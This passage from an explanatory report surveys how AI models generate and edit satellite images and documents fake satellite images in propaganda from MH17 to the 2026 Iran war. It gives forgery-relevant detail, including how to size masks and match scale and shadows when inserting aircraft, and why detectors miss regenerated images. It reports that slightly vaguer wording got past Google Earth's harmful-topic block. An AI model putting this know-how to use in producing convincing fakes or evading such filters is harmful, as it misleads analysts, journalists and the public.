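x<sub>t+1</sub> = √a<sub>t+1</sub> x̂<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − a<sub>t+1</sub>) ε<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, c<sub>field</sub>)

The noise here comes from the network's own predictions rather than from a random draw, so the noisy latent still determines where the road and trees belong. At a chosen noise level, t*, the software turns round and removes the noise with the warehouse as the condition:

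x<sub>t−1</sub> = √a<sub>t−1</sub> x̂<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − a<sub>t−1</sub>) ε<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, c<sub>warehouse</sub>)

The estimate x̂<sub>0</sub> uses whichever condition applies in that direction. Outside the rectangle the two maps agree, so the process roughly reverses itself and restores the road and the remaining field. Inside it, the new map steers the model towards generating a roof. A low t* preserves more of the original but may leave the warehouse faint or incomplete. Raising t* allows a bigger change but is more likely to alter the surroundings.

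The user gets two aligned images, one with the field and one with the warehouse, and map data for each. Such pairs could show residents what a planned development might look like, or train software to spot new buildings. The "before" image can be a real photograph or one the model generated.

Editing preserves the surroundings only approximately. The method treats the network's noise estimates as nearly constant from one step to the next, and strong guidance magnifies the resulting errors. OSMGen can use weaker guidance because the masks already constrain the image strongly. Ziashahabi and colleagues report no changes outside the edited areas, but they show only a few examples and do not measure the differences. The model might also omit an access road or loading yard that a real warehouse would need, unless the user draws those too.

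### VectorSynth and the meaning of each shape

*VectorSynth* (Cher, Wei and colleagues, 2025), from the same university as GeoSynth, gives every map shape its own description. The paper points out that "building height 5m" and "building height 30m" are nearly the same text but may describe a small house and a block of flats. A language model that has never compared such phrases with satellite images may treat them as almost the same.

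The team trained a model called COSA to connect the descriptions with how the things they describe look from above. One network converts the pixels inside a shape into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the shape's tags. Training makes the two lists more similar when they belong to the same shape and less similar when they do not. In a test on shapes in satellite images, COSA chose the right broad tag, such as "building", 83% of the time, compared with 43% for the standard CLIP model. For detailed tags, such as "apartments", the figures were 77% and 29%.

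To generate an image, VectorSynth gives each pixel the numbers for its tags. A small adapter reduces these to three channels, like the red, green and blue of a picture, and passes them to ControlNet. A caption describes the whole scene.

The data set has about 20,000 tiles, each 512 pixels wide, from five cities. The team used tiles of Los Angeles, New York, Paris and Berlin for training and kept all the Chicago tiles for testing. The tiles contain about 1,000 tags in more than 400,000 combinations. The team used only tiles where map features covered at least 70% of the area, which excluded many poorly mapped places.

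On test tiles from the four training cities, VectorSynth had an FID of 29.2, compared with 95.3 for GeoSynth. Its SSIM was 0.21, compared with GeoSynth's 0.16. On PSNR, which compares brightness pixel by pixel and is higher for closer matches, VectorSynth scored 14.2 decibels and GeoSynth 9.9. Most of the improvement came from using the tags as text, since VectorSynth's FID was 33.1 even with an ordinary CLIP text encoder in place of COSA.

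VectorSynth also did better at editing parts of real scenes, with an FID of 11.3 compared with 16.2 for GeoSynth combined with inpainting. These scores are lower than those for whole images because both methods kept the original pixels outside the edited areas.

Sydney was much harder, partly because many tiles there had few or no OSM tags. VectorSynth scored 177 on FID, slightly worse than GeoSynth's 170. The team reduced VectorSynth's score to 154 by using software to identify and label more shapes in the real satellite images of Sydney, so this method would not help someone trying to show a poorly mapped place without a photograph of it.

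### Newer models and wider coverage

*TerraDiT* (Sastry, Cher and colleagues, 2026) used 2 million images from around the world, at about 1 metre per pixel, rather than images of a handful of cities. The user places points on an empty canvas and describes what should appear at each. The model estimates how large an area each description should affect, so "small building" affects a smaller patch than a larger feature would. In one example, two points were enough to produce a continuous canal.

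TerraDiT uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, in place of Stable Diffusion's main network. It learns to predict the direction from noise towards an image rather than the noise itself. It generates an image in about 0.14 seconds on a high-end graphics card.

Three months later, *TerraDiT-Ω* (Wei, Sastry and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to outlines, lines and boxes. The model reads the coordinates of these shapes directly, so crossing roads remain separate objects, whereas an overpass on a flat map tile can look just like a junction. In the paper's comparison, the model drew overpasses correctly where GeoSynth and VectorSynth confused which road passed over the other. This addresses one of the failures in the Scottish images.

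The FID scores look like a steady advance, but they depend heavily on the test images:

| Test images | GeoSynth with OSM | VectorSynth | TerraDiT-Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles near ten US cities | 13.0 | – | – |
| VectorSynth's four training cities | 95.3 | 29.2 | – |
| Chicago | 108.3 | 41.1 | – |
| Sydney | 170.3 | 177.2 | – |
| Random tiles from around the world | 53.9 | 95.2 | 9.3 |
| Densely mapped tiles from that sample | 82.3 | 72.3 | 18.2 |

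VectorSynth beats GeoSynth easily in the cities it trained on, but loses by a wide margin on the worldwide sample. TerraDiT-Ω has an advantage in the last two rows because its training and test tiles come from the same collection, which the other two models had not trained on. Given the size of the gap, TerraDiT-Ω is probably still the best of the three. But a score from one paper is weak evidence of how a model would perform on an airfield in a country absent from its training images.

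MetaEarth (2024) aimed for global coverage by first generating a coarse view of a region and then filling in finer detail. Most map-steered models still work on separate tiles, as the older GANs did, and Espinosa and Crowley listed smooth transitions between tiles as future work.

There is much less to report on images from other sensors. GeoSynth produces only ordinary colour images, though Sastry and colleagues suggest that its design could extend to radar. The radar research that Prasain describes turns genuine radar images into optical ones. Other researchers have generated multispectral images with GANs. A forger using GeoSynth would therefore need another method to produce a near-infrared band or a radar image that agreed with the colour picture.

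### Realism, fidelity and truth

A generated image can succeed or fail separately on realism, fidelity and truth. Realism is how much it looks like a genuine satellite image, fidelity is how well it matches the map or other instructions, and truth is whether it shows what was on the ground at the stated time. Researchers have good tools for measuring realism and some for measuring fidelity, but hardly any of their tests check for truth.

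FID measures realism across a whole collection of images, so one absurd image among thousands barely affects it. It can also worsen while other scores improve. Prasain steered a model with OSM tiles and with a wavelet transform of those tiles, which picks out edges in different directions. With the wavelets alone, the images of Nepal had an FID of 79 and an SSIM of 0.20. With both inputs at full strength, the SSIM rose to 0.23, but the FID worsened to 106 and the images looked worse. The test set had only 491 pairs, too few for a reliable FID, though Prasain found the same pattern on the pix2pix data.

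Fidelity needs a different test. Cher and colleagues ran recognition software on generated and real images of the same places and checked how often it assigned the mapped label to the right pixels:

| Map label | GeoSynth | VectorSynth | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 19.5% | 32.0% | 32.4% |
| School | 0.5% | 11.4% | 20.7% |
| Industrial | 4.2% | 18.2% | 36.2% |
| Farmland | 2.4% | 16.8% | 55.2% |
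| Railway | 2.9% | 13.5% | 42.0% |

VectorSynth's buildings were almost as recognisable as real ones. Its railways and industrial areas were much less so, and an intelligence analyst would probably care more about those than about houses. But the recognition software was not very accurate even on real images, so the comparison between columns is more informative than any single percentage.

Wei and colleagues trained a program on generated images to name objects, then tested it on real images. It was right 79% of the time after training on TerraDiT-Ω's images, 65% with GeoSynth's and 62% with VectorSynth's. Perfect images would have given 84%. By this test, the objects in TerraDiT-Ω's images closely resemble their labels.

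SSIM and PSNR come closest to measuring accuracy, because they compare each generated image with a real photograph of the same place. But they measure similarity in patterns and brightness, not whether the objects shown are really there. All three versions of Prasain's model added buildings where the real image had none. One extra house in a large field could change an analyst's conclusion but would barely affect either score.

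In the warehouse example, a perfect model would draw a convincing roof exactly where the edited map required it. The image would score well on realism and fidelity but would still be false, because the field is empty. Better fidelity makes an image more truthful only if the map is accurate and current.

The diffusion model still has to fill in whatever the map leaves out, as pix2pix did. OpenStreetMap may show an aircraft apron, but it does not record how many aircraft stood there on a given morning, so an analyst counting aircraft in the generated image would be counting ones the model made up.

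## Adding buildings, roads and terrain to real images

Someone who wants to show six extra aircraft on an apron can add them to a genuine image of the airfield, which is easier than generating the apron as well. In an image of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, at half a metre per pixel, an airliner fits into a square of 80 by 80 pixels, or about 0.04% of the picture, so nearly all of the image can stay as the satellite recorded it.

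This makes editing a different problem from generation. A model that generates a whole image has to get the roads, season, haze and direction of the light right, whereas an edited image keeps all of these from the original, along with the correct location.

The drawback of adding content to a real image is that viewers can compare it with the real things around it. Few would notice if all the shadows in a wholly synthetic image pointed slightly the wrong way, but a fake hangar's shadow may fall next to that of a real hangar. *PDA++* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that an added object can fail to fit. It may be in an implausible place, such as a ship on land. It may keep the lighting, sensor response or viewing angle of the image it came from. Or its texture may be rougher or smoother than the ground around it, which shows most at the edges. A forger has to avoid all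 three, because an aircraft on a roof looks wrong even if its lighting is correct.

### Splicing

The oldest method is splicing, which adds content from another photograph. In *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset*, Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory made 20 splices and 10 generative edits to test detectors. They took their images from Functional Map of the World, a public collection of more than a million satellite pictures from about 200 countries.

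The simplest splices consist of a random square cut from one image and pasted at a random spot in another, called the base image. Pixels in the collection range from 0.31 metres to 1 metre wide on the ground, so the square may have to be resized to match the base image's scale. Suppose the base image has half-metre pixels and the pasted square should be 64 pixels wide, or 32 metres. If the other image has 0.31-metre pixels, the software has to cut out a square about 103 pixels wide and shrink it to 64. Otherwise, everything in the pasted square would be about 60% too large.

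The team made the other splices more carefully. They used Segment Anything, a program that outlines objects in pictures, to cut out objects such as a car, a swimming pool, a helipad and a runway. They checked the outlines and pasted each object by hand in a place where it made sense.

A spliced object comes from a real satellite image, so details such as an aircraft's engines and tail are in the right places. But the object also keeps the lighting from the day it was photographed. If the forger turns an aircraft to face its parking stand, any shadow cut out with it turns too, and may then point in a different direction from the other shadows on the airfield.

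### How inpainting fills a gap

Inpainting avoids some of these mismatches by having a model generate the object to fit its location in the image. The user supplies a mask, an image the same size as the original that marks which pixels to replace.

One way to do this is RePaint, a method that needs no special training. According to *Diffusion Models for Wireless Transceivers* (2025), each of its steps starts like any other step of a diffusion model, by making the whole noisy image slightly cleaner. The software then throws away the model's version of everything outside the mask and puts the real image back there, with as much noise as that stage calls for. With m equal to 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, x<sub>0</sub> for the original image and the same a<sub>t</sub> and ε as before, the result is

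x<sub>t−1</sub> = m x<sup>new</sup><sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − m)(√a<sub>t−1</sub> x<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − a<sub>t−1</sub>) ε)

On its own, this tends to leave a visible join, because the model drew its part before the real surroundings were restored. RePaint therefore adds some noise again and repeats the step, so that the model can fit the new part to the real image beside it. After enough repetitions, a road that enters the masked area should continue inside it.

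Users can control the new content with text. *Text2Earth* (2025) presents a model that added an oil tank to a meadow, ran a road through a forest and turned a lake into grassland, using a mask and a short instruction for each edit. The model can also fill in ground hidden by cloud. This is useful, but the filled-in ground is a prediction that may be wrong.

### RSPaint and the reference object

For their generative edits, Arndt and colleagues used RSPaint, a version of Stable Diffusion that takes a picture of the desired object instead of a written description. Immanuel, Cho and colleagues (2025) at TelePIX in Seoul introduced it in *Tackling Few-Shot Segmentation in Remote Sensing via Inpainting Diffusion Model*. They chose pictures because many objects look alike from above and are hard to describe in words.

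Nobody had a collection of satellite images before and after an object was added to them, so the team trained the model on ordinary images in which boxes already marked the objects. Software blanked out a box, and the model learned to restore the original image using the missing piece as its reference picture.

A model could pass that exercise by pasting the piece back. To prevent this, the software compresses the reference picture into a single list of numbers, which can record what kind of object it shows but not every pixel. RSPaint therefore draws a new boat that resembles the reference boat. This helps it fit the boat into its surroundings, but a forger who needs one exact type of aircraft presumably can't rely on getting it.

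Arndt and colleagues go through the following steps to add, say, an airliner to an apron:

1. They choose a base image, a reference picture of an airliner, and a mask at the spot where the aircraft should stand.
2. They cut a smaller square out of the base image, centred on the mask.
3. RSPaint fills the masked part of that square with a new airliner, using the apron around it as context.
4. Software resizes the result to match the square they cut out.
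5. It copies only the masked part back into the full image.

TelePIX built RSPaint to produce training images for software that recognises rare objects. To test it, the team gave recognition programs only five real examples of each object, then added either pasted copies of those objects or about 1,000 RSPaint images of each kind. The scores below are for one program, Mask2Former, and measure how well the area it marked overlapped with the true area, where 100 is a perfect match.

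| Object | Real examples only | With pasted copies | With RSPaint images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 10.6 | 16.5 | 72.5 |
| Farmland | 9.3 | 36.2 | 45.4 |
| Bridge | 22.1 | 14.6 | 57.2 |
| Sports field | 20.9 | 41.7 | 66.4 |

Pasted bridges made the program worse. Immanuel and colleagues think this is because a bridge has to join two stretches of road, and a pasted one usually doesn't. RSPaint could draw the bridge to fit. The scores are fairly strong evidence that RSPaint's objects have the right general appearance, but we can infer little from them about deception, because a program can learn from pictures that would never fool a person.

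### Why the size goes wrong

RSPaint does not account for the real size of objects. It tends to fill the mask it is given, and in one example from Immanuel and colleagues it enlarged a boat until it was clearly too big for the nearby buildings. The mask therefore has to match the object's real size in metres. A 40-metre airliner is about 129 pixels long in a reference picture with 0.31-metre pixels, but should be only 80 pixels long in a base image with half-metre pixels. Keeping the 129 pixels would make the aircraft about 65 metres long. Analysts routinely measure objects in satellite images, so an error like that is easy to catch.

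The mask also has to fill a suitable share of the model's input image. Immanuel and colleagues found that results looked most realistic at roughly 15% to 30%, though they give no scores for this. The airliner's mask, at 80 by 80 pixels, fills just under 10% of a 256 by 256 pixel square, which is too little. Cutting a square between about 146 and 207 pixels wide brings the share into the right range.

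Using the full image would be far worse. If software shrank it from 4,096 pixels across to 512, a common working size for Stable Diffusion, the space for the airliner would be 10 pixels wide. That is little more than one cell of the latent, the compressed grid in which the model generates the image.

Cutting a smaller square solves this for an airliner but works less well for a car. At half a metre per pixel, a car covers about 9 by 4 pixels, so it would fill 15% to 30% of a square only if the square were 11 to 15 pixels wide. That square would cover 6 to 8 metres of ground, hardly enough to show which way the road runs. This may be why Arndt and colleagues' collection has a car among its splices, while its generative edits show larger things, such as an aeroplane, a building and a running track.

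Errors of scale are harder to spot in terrain than in roads, because a field or a patch of bare earth has no standard size. Added terrain still has to fit what borders it, so a new lake should have a plausible shore and a dirt road should lead somewhere. Buildings are in between, because their sizes vary a lot but their doors, nearby parked cars and neighbouring buildings show the scale.

Arndt and colleagues chose the locations for all but the random splices by hand, which is one reason their collection contains only 30 fakes. PDA++ automates that choice. Its planning step rates each possible position and direction by the free space, the layout of the scene and the appropriate size for the object, then picks the best. While drawing the object, PDA++ compares the texture inside the mask with the texture just outside and corrects the difference. It can add several objects in turn, taking account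 of those already placed.

Dong and colleagues tested their method in the same way as TelePIX, by training recognition software on the results. On optical images, the average score rose by 17.7 points, from about 61 to 79. They also added ships to radar images, which improved ship detection by 4.1 points. The two gains come from different tests with different data, so the smaller one does not necessarily mean that the radar ships were less realistic. The radar results show that object insertion is no longer limited to ordinary colour pictures. The method's FID of 6.3 for whole images is not comparable with the scores of the map-steered models, because most of each picture is real.

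### Edits that redraw the whole picture

In their last step, Arndt and colleagues copy only the masked part back into the original image, so every pixel outside the mask stays identical. Many inpainting tools leave this step out.

Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (*TGIF2*, 2026) call an edit spliced if only the selected pixels change, and fully regenerated if the model produces the entire picture again. They asked a model to add skis to an ordinary photograph. The regenerated version also had slightly different teeth, sunglasses and beard, which the model was supposed to leave alone.

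Editing one part of an image can degrade the rest. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos (2026), in *DiffusionPrint*, explain that the model blends the new and real parts in a compressed form, called the latent, and the decoder then turns the whole latent back into pixels. The real parts lose some of their finest detail in this compression. The loss hardly matters in a portrait, but a car in a satellite image may cover only about one latent cell, so the decoder could smudge or drop real cars far from the edit.

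A regenerated image still counts here as an edited satellite image because most of its content comes from a real one, although hardly any of its pixels do. Splicing leaves a border between the real and new pixels that can expose a forgery. Regenerating the image avoids that border but removes the sensor's original noise everywhere, which can also expose the forgery. Detectors that look for a patch whose noise differs from the rest can therefore find splices but often miss regenerated images.

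Both approaches usually change only the three colour bands, so the new airliner would be missing from the near-infrared band unless the forger altered that too.

### General-purpose editors

RSPaint takes some skill to use, while commercial editors need only a picture and an instruction. *SatEdit* (Talha and Amer, 2026) tested how well such editors handle overhead images by having Google's Nano Banana 2, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and the freely available Qwen-Image-Edit add or remove objects inside a mask.

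The image-editing models made some odd mistakes. When Talha and Amer asked for a road, Nano Banana 2 drew a white strip that did not look like a road, and Qwen added a second road at right angles to the requested one. GPT Image 2 put extra houses outside the mask. Nano Banana 2 replaced a commercial building with a park when asked only to remove the building. Qwen also drew one structure as if seen from an angle instead of from directly above.

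The editors also changed the rest of the picture more than a viewer might guess. Outside the mask, Nano Banana 2 had a PSNR of 15.6 decibels and the other two about 14, or a typical brightness error of roughly 40 to 50 levels out of 256. A slight shift of the whole picture may explain part of this error, because even a small misalignment lowers PSNR. Still, the scores suggest that these editors redraw the whole scene. Nano Banana 2 did much better when removing objects, at 22.1 decibels.

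The test used only 20 images, and Talha and Amer were comparing the editors with a tool of their own, so the ranking is weak evidence. The two independent researchers built their tool by adapting Qwen's editor to satellite images, using only one rented graphics card and 1,014 pictures. To teach it to add objects, they used other software to erase objects from real images, then trained the editor to put them back. It followed the instructions slightly better than the commercial editors but preserved the surroundings less well than Nano Banana 2.

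### Google Earth's "create image" button

On 30 July 2026, Google added Nano Banana 2 to the web version of Google Earth, where users reach it through a button labelled "create image". Horowitz (2026) announced the feature for Google in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* and suggested five uses. Teachers could show Pompeii as it looked in 78 AD, and other users could make an infographic about the Statue of Liberty, fill an empty lot in Tokyo with shops, place a cabin by a lake, or turn Google's campus into a science-fiction city.

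According to *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* by the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM, the feature was available worldwide from the first day, without a waiting list or a fee. It took the real imagery of the chosen spot and returned a picture with the same light, angle and colours. Users could improve the result with a "refine" button.

Researchers and journalists started testing it within hours. Henk van Ess, a Dutch specialist in online investigation, used it to add a nuclear plant in Iran, refugees near the Mexican border, a fatal crash on a street in Amsterdam and a bomb crater by a hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists made the fake missile silo mentioned earlier. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* describes how its reporter created images of missile sites in Iran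 and craters on an American air base.

Joseph Cox, a reporter for the news site 404 Media, used Google Earth's AI to add a blast crater to an image of Los Angeles and protesters to the edge of Google's campus, according to Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* (2026). 404 Media, which titled its report *Google Earth's New AI Lets Anyone Fabricate Completely Bullshit Satellite Images*, also added skyscrapers to a rural area and a homeless encampment to Los Angeles.

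The French news agency AFP tested the feature on the Friday, after Google had defended it. According to AFP's report on CTV News, the tests produced images of an explosion in Paris, a nuclear site in Iran, a bomb crater in Russia, an Islamic State training ground in Syria and floods across Bangladesh. They also produced an image of a suspicious warehouse full of vans in the US state of Georgia, which could have fed false stories about election fraud there. The BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, generated images of a collapsed Eiffel Tower, a sinkhole swallowing the Great Pyramid and Russian tanks in Kyiv.

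Google had said that it prevented "image creation on harmful topics". BBC Verify found that the block existed but that slightly vaguer wording got past it. Such a block was probably bound to miss some harmful requests, because a crater, a silo or a warehouse is harmless to draw and becomes harmful only when someone presents it as real at a particular place. To catch those requests, the software would have to infer what the user intended to do with the picture.

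Google also said in its defence that the generated pictures never appeared in the shared map and that each carried an invisible watermark called SynthID. Both points were true, but critics replied that fakes spread as screenshots on social media, where hardly anyone checks for an invisible watermark. BBC Verify and van Ess also found that checks for the watermark did not always work.

Google Earth gave some protection against fakes, since anyone who doubted a picture could look up the same spot. This check works reasonably well for a nuclear plant, which takes years to build. Fakes of recent damage, such as a bomb crater, were the most likely to spread during a war, but they were also the hardest to disprove this way, because Google Earth's images are often months or years old and would show intact ground even if the attack had happened.

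The next day, Google wrote on X that it was "rolling back" the feature while it worked on stronger safeguards. It said that professionals had found good uses for the feature, but that other people were sharing screenshots that appeared to break its rules. PC Gamer's *Google Earth let me turn my hometown into a warzone* dates the post to about 11 a.m. Pacific time on 31 July.

Google called this a pause. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) reported that the company planned to bring the feature back with stricter limits. A week later, Google did not immediately answer when Fortune magazine asked whether the feature would return (Hong, 2026, *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*). No report of a relaunch seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

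### What the episode changed

The button added very little to what people could already do, so withdrawing it only removed a shortcut. Talha and Amer had tested the same model, Nano Banana 2, on overhead images that month, and anyone could put a Google Earth screenshot into an image editor. Someone had evidently done much the same in the spring to make the Tehran Times' radar picture, which Taipei Times (2026) describes as an AI-manipulated version of a Google Earth image.

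Making fakes easier to produce still matters. BOOM points out that the radar picture had taken several manual steps, which Google reduced to writing one sentence. Jake Godin of Bellingcat made the same point to NPR and expected more fakes as a result. The saved effort would make little difference to a propaganda office, but it would help bored or angry people with no editing skills, who are much more numerous during a crisis.

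Van Ess was more worried about the platform than the technology, because he thought a fake from Google Earth doesn't need to be very convincing when it "inherits the credibility of the map it was born on". Pixel Envy's *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran* quotes a passage in which he wrote that Google's imagery is so useful as a reference because every frame has a date. Investigators compare a new picture with the dated one to see what has changed. A generated picture looks like the reference imagery but doesn't show the place as it was on any date. The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch* adds his complaint that users could add a false building to Google Earth with a single sentence, while removing a real one takes a government request.

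This argument is convincing for people who recognise the style of Google Earth and trust it. It is less convincing for everyone else, because on a phone a Google Earth screenshot looks the same as one altered in another program. The map had made the fake radar picture look credible without any button.

Some critics went further. The X account OSINTtechnical, which has nearly two million followers, wrote of "immediate, catastrophic damage to the credibility of satellite imagery". Ross Burley, who runs the Centre for Information Resilience in London, told AFP that decades of trust could be lost overnight. Nobody appears to have measured whether trust in satellite images fell between July and August, and a feature that lasted one day seems unlikely to have had such a large effect by itself.

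The known images also come mostly from people who were testing the tool and said so, though GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies pictures from wars, saw others inventing military positions and relabelling buildings as schools. None of the reports on the episode describes a picture from the button that fooled a newsroom or an analyst, or shows how many attempts failed. Testers naturally published their best fakes, and Talha and Amer's white strip suggests that Nano Banana 2 made bad ones too.

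A more likely harm is that publicity makes it easier to dismiss genuine images. Van Ess wrote that an official confronted with a real photograph of an atrocity can call it AI without using the tool himself, because he only needs "everyone to know the tool exists". Google's withdrawal could not undo that awareness, and coverage of the fakes, including van Ess's own, must have added to it.

Korda warned that a government with influence over a mapping company could ask it to edit the site of a new missile silo until it no longer looks suspicious, rather than blur it. The base imagery itself would then be false. The shared map's clean record in July does not rule this out. Korda doubts that such an edit would fool another country's military intelligence, but it would mislead journalists and independent analysts who have only the public map.

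## Fake satellite images used in public since 2014

Governments and their supporters had been publishing false satellite images as real for twelve years before Google Earth's button appeared, and the best-known of these images did not require AI.

### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Four days later, Russia's Ministry of Defence showed six satellite images at a press conference and put them on its website. Two supposedly showed a Ukrainian base north of Donetsk, with a Buk missile launcher in the yard on 14 July and without it on 17 July. Another supposedly showed two Buk launchers near a village further east on the day of the crash. The ministry implied that Ukraine had moved its launchers into position and shot down the airliner.

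Ukraine's security service judged the images fake within nine days. Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015) presented signs of tampering. The metadata showed that someone had saved the pictures from Adobe Photoshop, but this is weak evidence because the ministry could have used Photoshop to add the labels. Bellingcat also used error level analysis, which is used to find areas of a JPEG whose compression differs from the rest, and concluded that someone had probably added a cloud. This is also doubtful, because blurry areas can give the same result and Bellingcat compared the suspicious cloud with only one real cloud.

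The ground in the pictures was much better evidence. Bellingcat's readers paid for an image of the base that the American company DigitalGlobe had taken at 11:08 local time on 17 July, at most 36 minutes from the time on the ministry's picture. Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) shows the launcher still in the yard. The ministry's pictures also showed vegetation that was gone by 2 July and patches of worn grass that matched a Google Earth image from 30 May, so they were weeks old, although the ministry had insisted that the location and time were "absolutely accurate". Separatists were besieging the base and had captured two of its soldiers on 16 July when the soldiers went into town for supplies. Bellingcat thought it highly improbable that anyone could have driven a missile launcher out and back the next day.

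In 2016 a second analysis, using the forensic software Tungstene, found heavy editing in the images. According to the Ukrainian human rights group KHPG, Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, said that someone had added clouds to some images and Buk launchers to others. The ministry therefore probably combined conventional edits with false dates.

In at least one technical study, which the newspaper Novaya Gazeta published in May 2015, Russian military engineers used the images, along with other evidence, to estimate where the missile came from. The Hague District Court (2022) later found that the missile came from a farm field in separatist-controlled territory. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service said in its *Prosecutor's reply May 16-17-18 May 2022* (2022) that the wider disinformation about the crash was meant to confuse the public and undermine trust in the investigation.

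### India and Pakistan in 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and afterwards people on both sides posted satellite images as proof of damage. The Indian broadcaster NDTV (2025) collected seven claims about Indian bases that Damien Symon, an independent imagery analyst, had checked:

| Base | Claim | What Symon found |
|---|---|---|
| Adampur | Damaged Su-30 fighter | A different aircraft under maintenance in March, near soot from engine tests |
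| Adampur | Destroyed S-400 air defence battery | Black spots added to the image |
| Adampur | Damage in a Chinese company's image | Vehicle tracks |
| Bhuj | Destroyed S-400 radar | Probably oil stains, photographed in February |
| Naliya | Bomb damage around the runway | The shadow of a cloud |
| Srinagar | Damage at the airport | No damage in other images, so someone had altered or misread this one |
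| Jammu | Damage at the airport | Marks added to an image from before the strikes |

Only two of the seven were clearly edited. Four others were genuine pictures that someone had misread or lied about. NDTV concludes that none of these sites suffered real damage, but Symon described the evidence from the Chinese image as inconclusive.

The fake S-400 picture drew more than a million views on X. Pham (2025), a journalist at France 24, compared it and the Jammu picture with Sentinel-2 images from 11 May, which showed none of the craters. This comparison is not decisive, because a small crater could be hard to see at Sentinel-2's resolution of 10 metres per pixel. NDTV reports that sharper images of Jammu taken after the strikes also showed no damage.

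Pakistan's army had officially claimed to have destroyed the S-400 battery. On 13 May the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, gave a speech at Adampur with an intact launcher behind him. Accounts supporting the Pakistani army replied that it had claimed only to have hit the radars, so the video of the launcher did not settle the argument.

An Indian account posted an AI-enhanced satellite image of real strike damage to a hangar at Pakistan's Bholari airbase. A Reddit user confirmed that AI had been used. The image was so sharp that one Facebook commenter praised India's satellites. Pham's team obtained the original from Maxar and found that some of the detail in the enhanced version was false. A low wall was missing, and the strips on the roof ran in the wrong direction.

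New fakes about the conflict were still appearing in January 2026. That month, the partisan Indian channel Republic World reported in *Pakistan's Fake Propaganda Falls Flat Again* (2026) that Symon had exposed images of supposed damage in Amritsar as fake.

### The "destroyed" radar in Qatar

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The same day, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had "completely destroyed" an American early-warning radar in Qatar, and the Tehran Times repeated the claim on X without a picture. The newspaper's fake "before" and "after" pictures began to spread the next day, according to BBC Verify findings reported by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB.

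The "before" picture actually showed a base in Bahrain and dated from 10 February 2025. In the "after" picture, supposedly taken a year later, a row of cars stood in exactly the same places. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, also noticed extra buildings at the top and bottom of the "after" picture. Google's detection tool found the company's SynthID watermark in that picture, so the forger had used a Google AI editor.

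DW counted more than 950,000 views of the newspaper's post. An AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn says the picture drew millions of views as it spread in several languages, a figure that presumably includes views of copies posted by other accounts.

An apparent Iranian drone did hit a radar dome at the base in Bahrain on the first day of the war. Genuine satellite images show damage to the white dome that appears in the fake, though the details differ. The Guards' claim about Qatar was also partly true. Beaule, Charalambous and Inal (2026), in *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck*, report that an image from 3 March showed debris from one face of the real radar and water from firefighting. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, analysed the image for ABC News. The available images suggest damage to part of the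 radar, not its complete destruction.

Anyone who took the fake as proof that Iran had hit nothing would therefore have been wrong. Lead Stories' *Fake Image Of Destroyed Early Warning AN/FPS-132 Radar In Qatar* (2026) avoided this mistake with another picture of the supposedly destroyed radar, which an X account posted on 3 March. It called the picture fake but treated the strike as unconfirmed. The picture showed a single octagonal antenna, while the real radar has three circular ones on a much larger building.

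Another popular fake made American and Israeli pilots look foolish by showing the outlines of three fighter jets painted on the ground at an Iranian airbase, with a bomb crater in the middle one. One post of the image received more than 224,000 reactions and 12,000 shares, according to Islam, a fact-checker at the Bangladeshi organisation Dismislab. The coordinates on the picture were gibberish, and AFP found a SynthID watermark in it.

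### Oil fires and the name MizarVision

Other fakes showed oil fields burning in Qatar. One had the logo of Gemini, Google's AI model, in its lower right corner, and its flames and smoke looked wrong for a view from orbit. DW found many reposts of it and concluded that someone had probably added the fires to a real image.

A second picture showed the Ras Laffan refinery in black and white, with several plumes of smoke. The plumes were all at nearly the same stage, which suggests that the forger had copied one of them several times. The oil tanks under the smoke matched those on Google Earth. There was real damage nearby in this case too, and Human Rights Watch's *locator map of Ras Laffan in Qatar* (2026) marks at least two damaged sections of the industrial city after Iranian attacks on 18 and 19 March.

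The account that posted the Ras Laffan picture used the name and logo of MizarVision, a Chinese company that publishes satellite images of American forces. DW reports that the account was an impostor. It was created in January and gave its location as "Chinatown, Portland". MizarVision publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and had warned in February that any X account in its name was fake.

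Vantor, formerly Maxar, blames MizarVision itself for another picture. On the first day of the war, Vantor released a black-and-white image of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base. A very similar colour picture then appeared on X, although the satellite that took the original, WorldView-1, records only black and white. "They ran it through an AI program and colorized it," Vantor's Stephen Wood said in SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* (2026). He said he had never before seen anyone digitally alter one of the company's images without permission.

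SpaceNews attributes the post to MizarVision and does not mention impostors. But the post appeared on X, where the company says it has no account, so an impostor probably posted it. Either the impostor or MizarVision could have added the colour, because an impostor could have copied a picture that the company had already colourised and published in China.

This is hard to resolve because MizarVision does not name the sources of its images, as the newsletter Pekingnology points out. The Chinese outlet Newsgd (2026), defending the company, wrote that they appear to be commercial images from Western firms, including Vantor. If so, MizarVision did reuse Vantor's work, but that is not evidence that it colourised this image. The United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision in May. Liu, in *Chinese company that tracked US bombers over Iran wears sanctions with pride*, reports that the company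 then advertised the sanctions with pride when recruiting staff.

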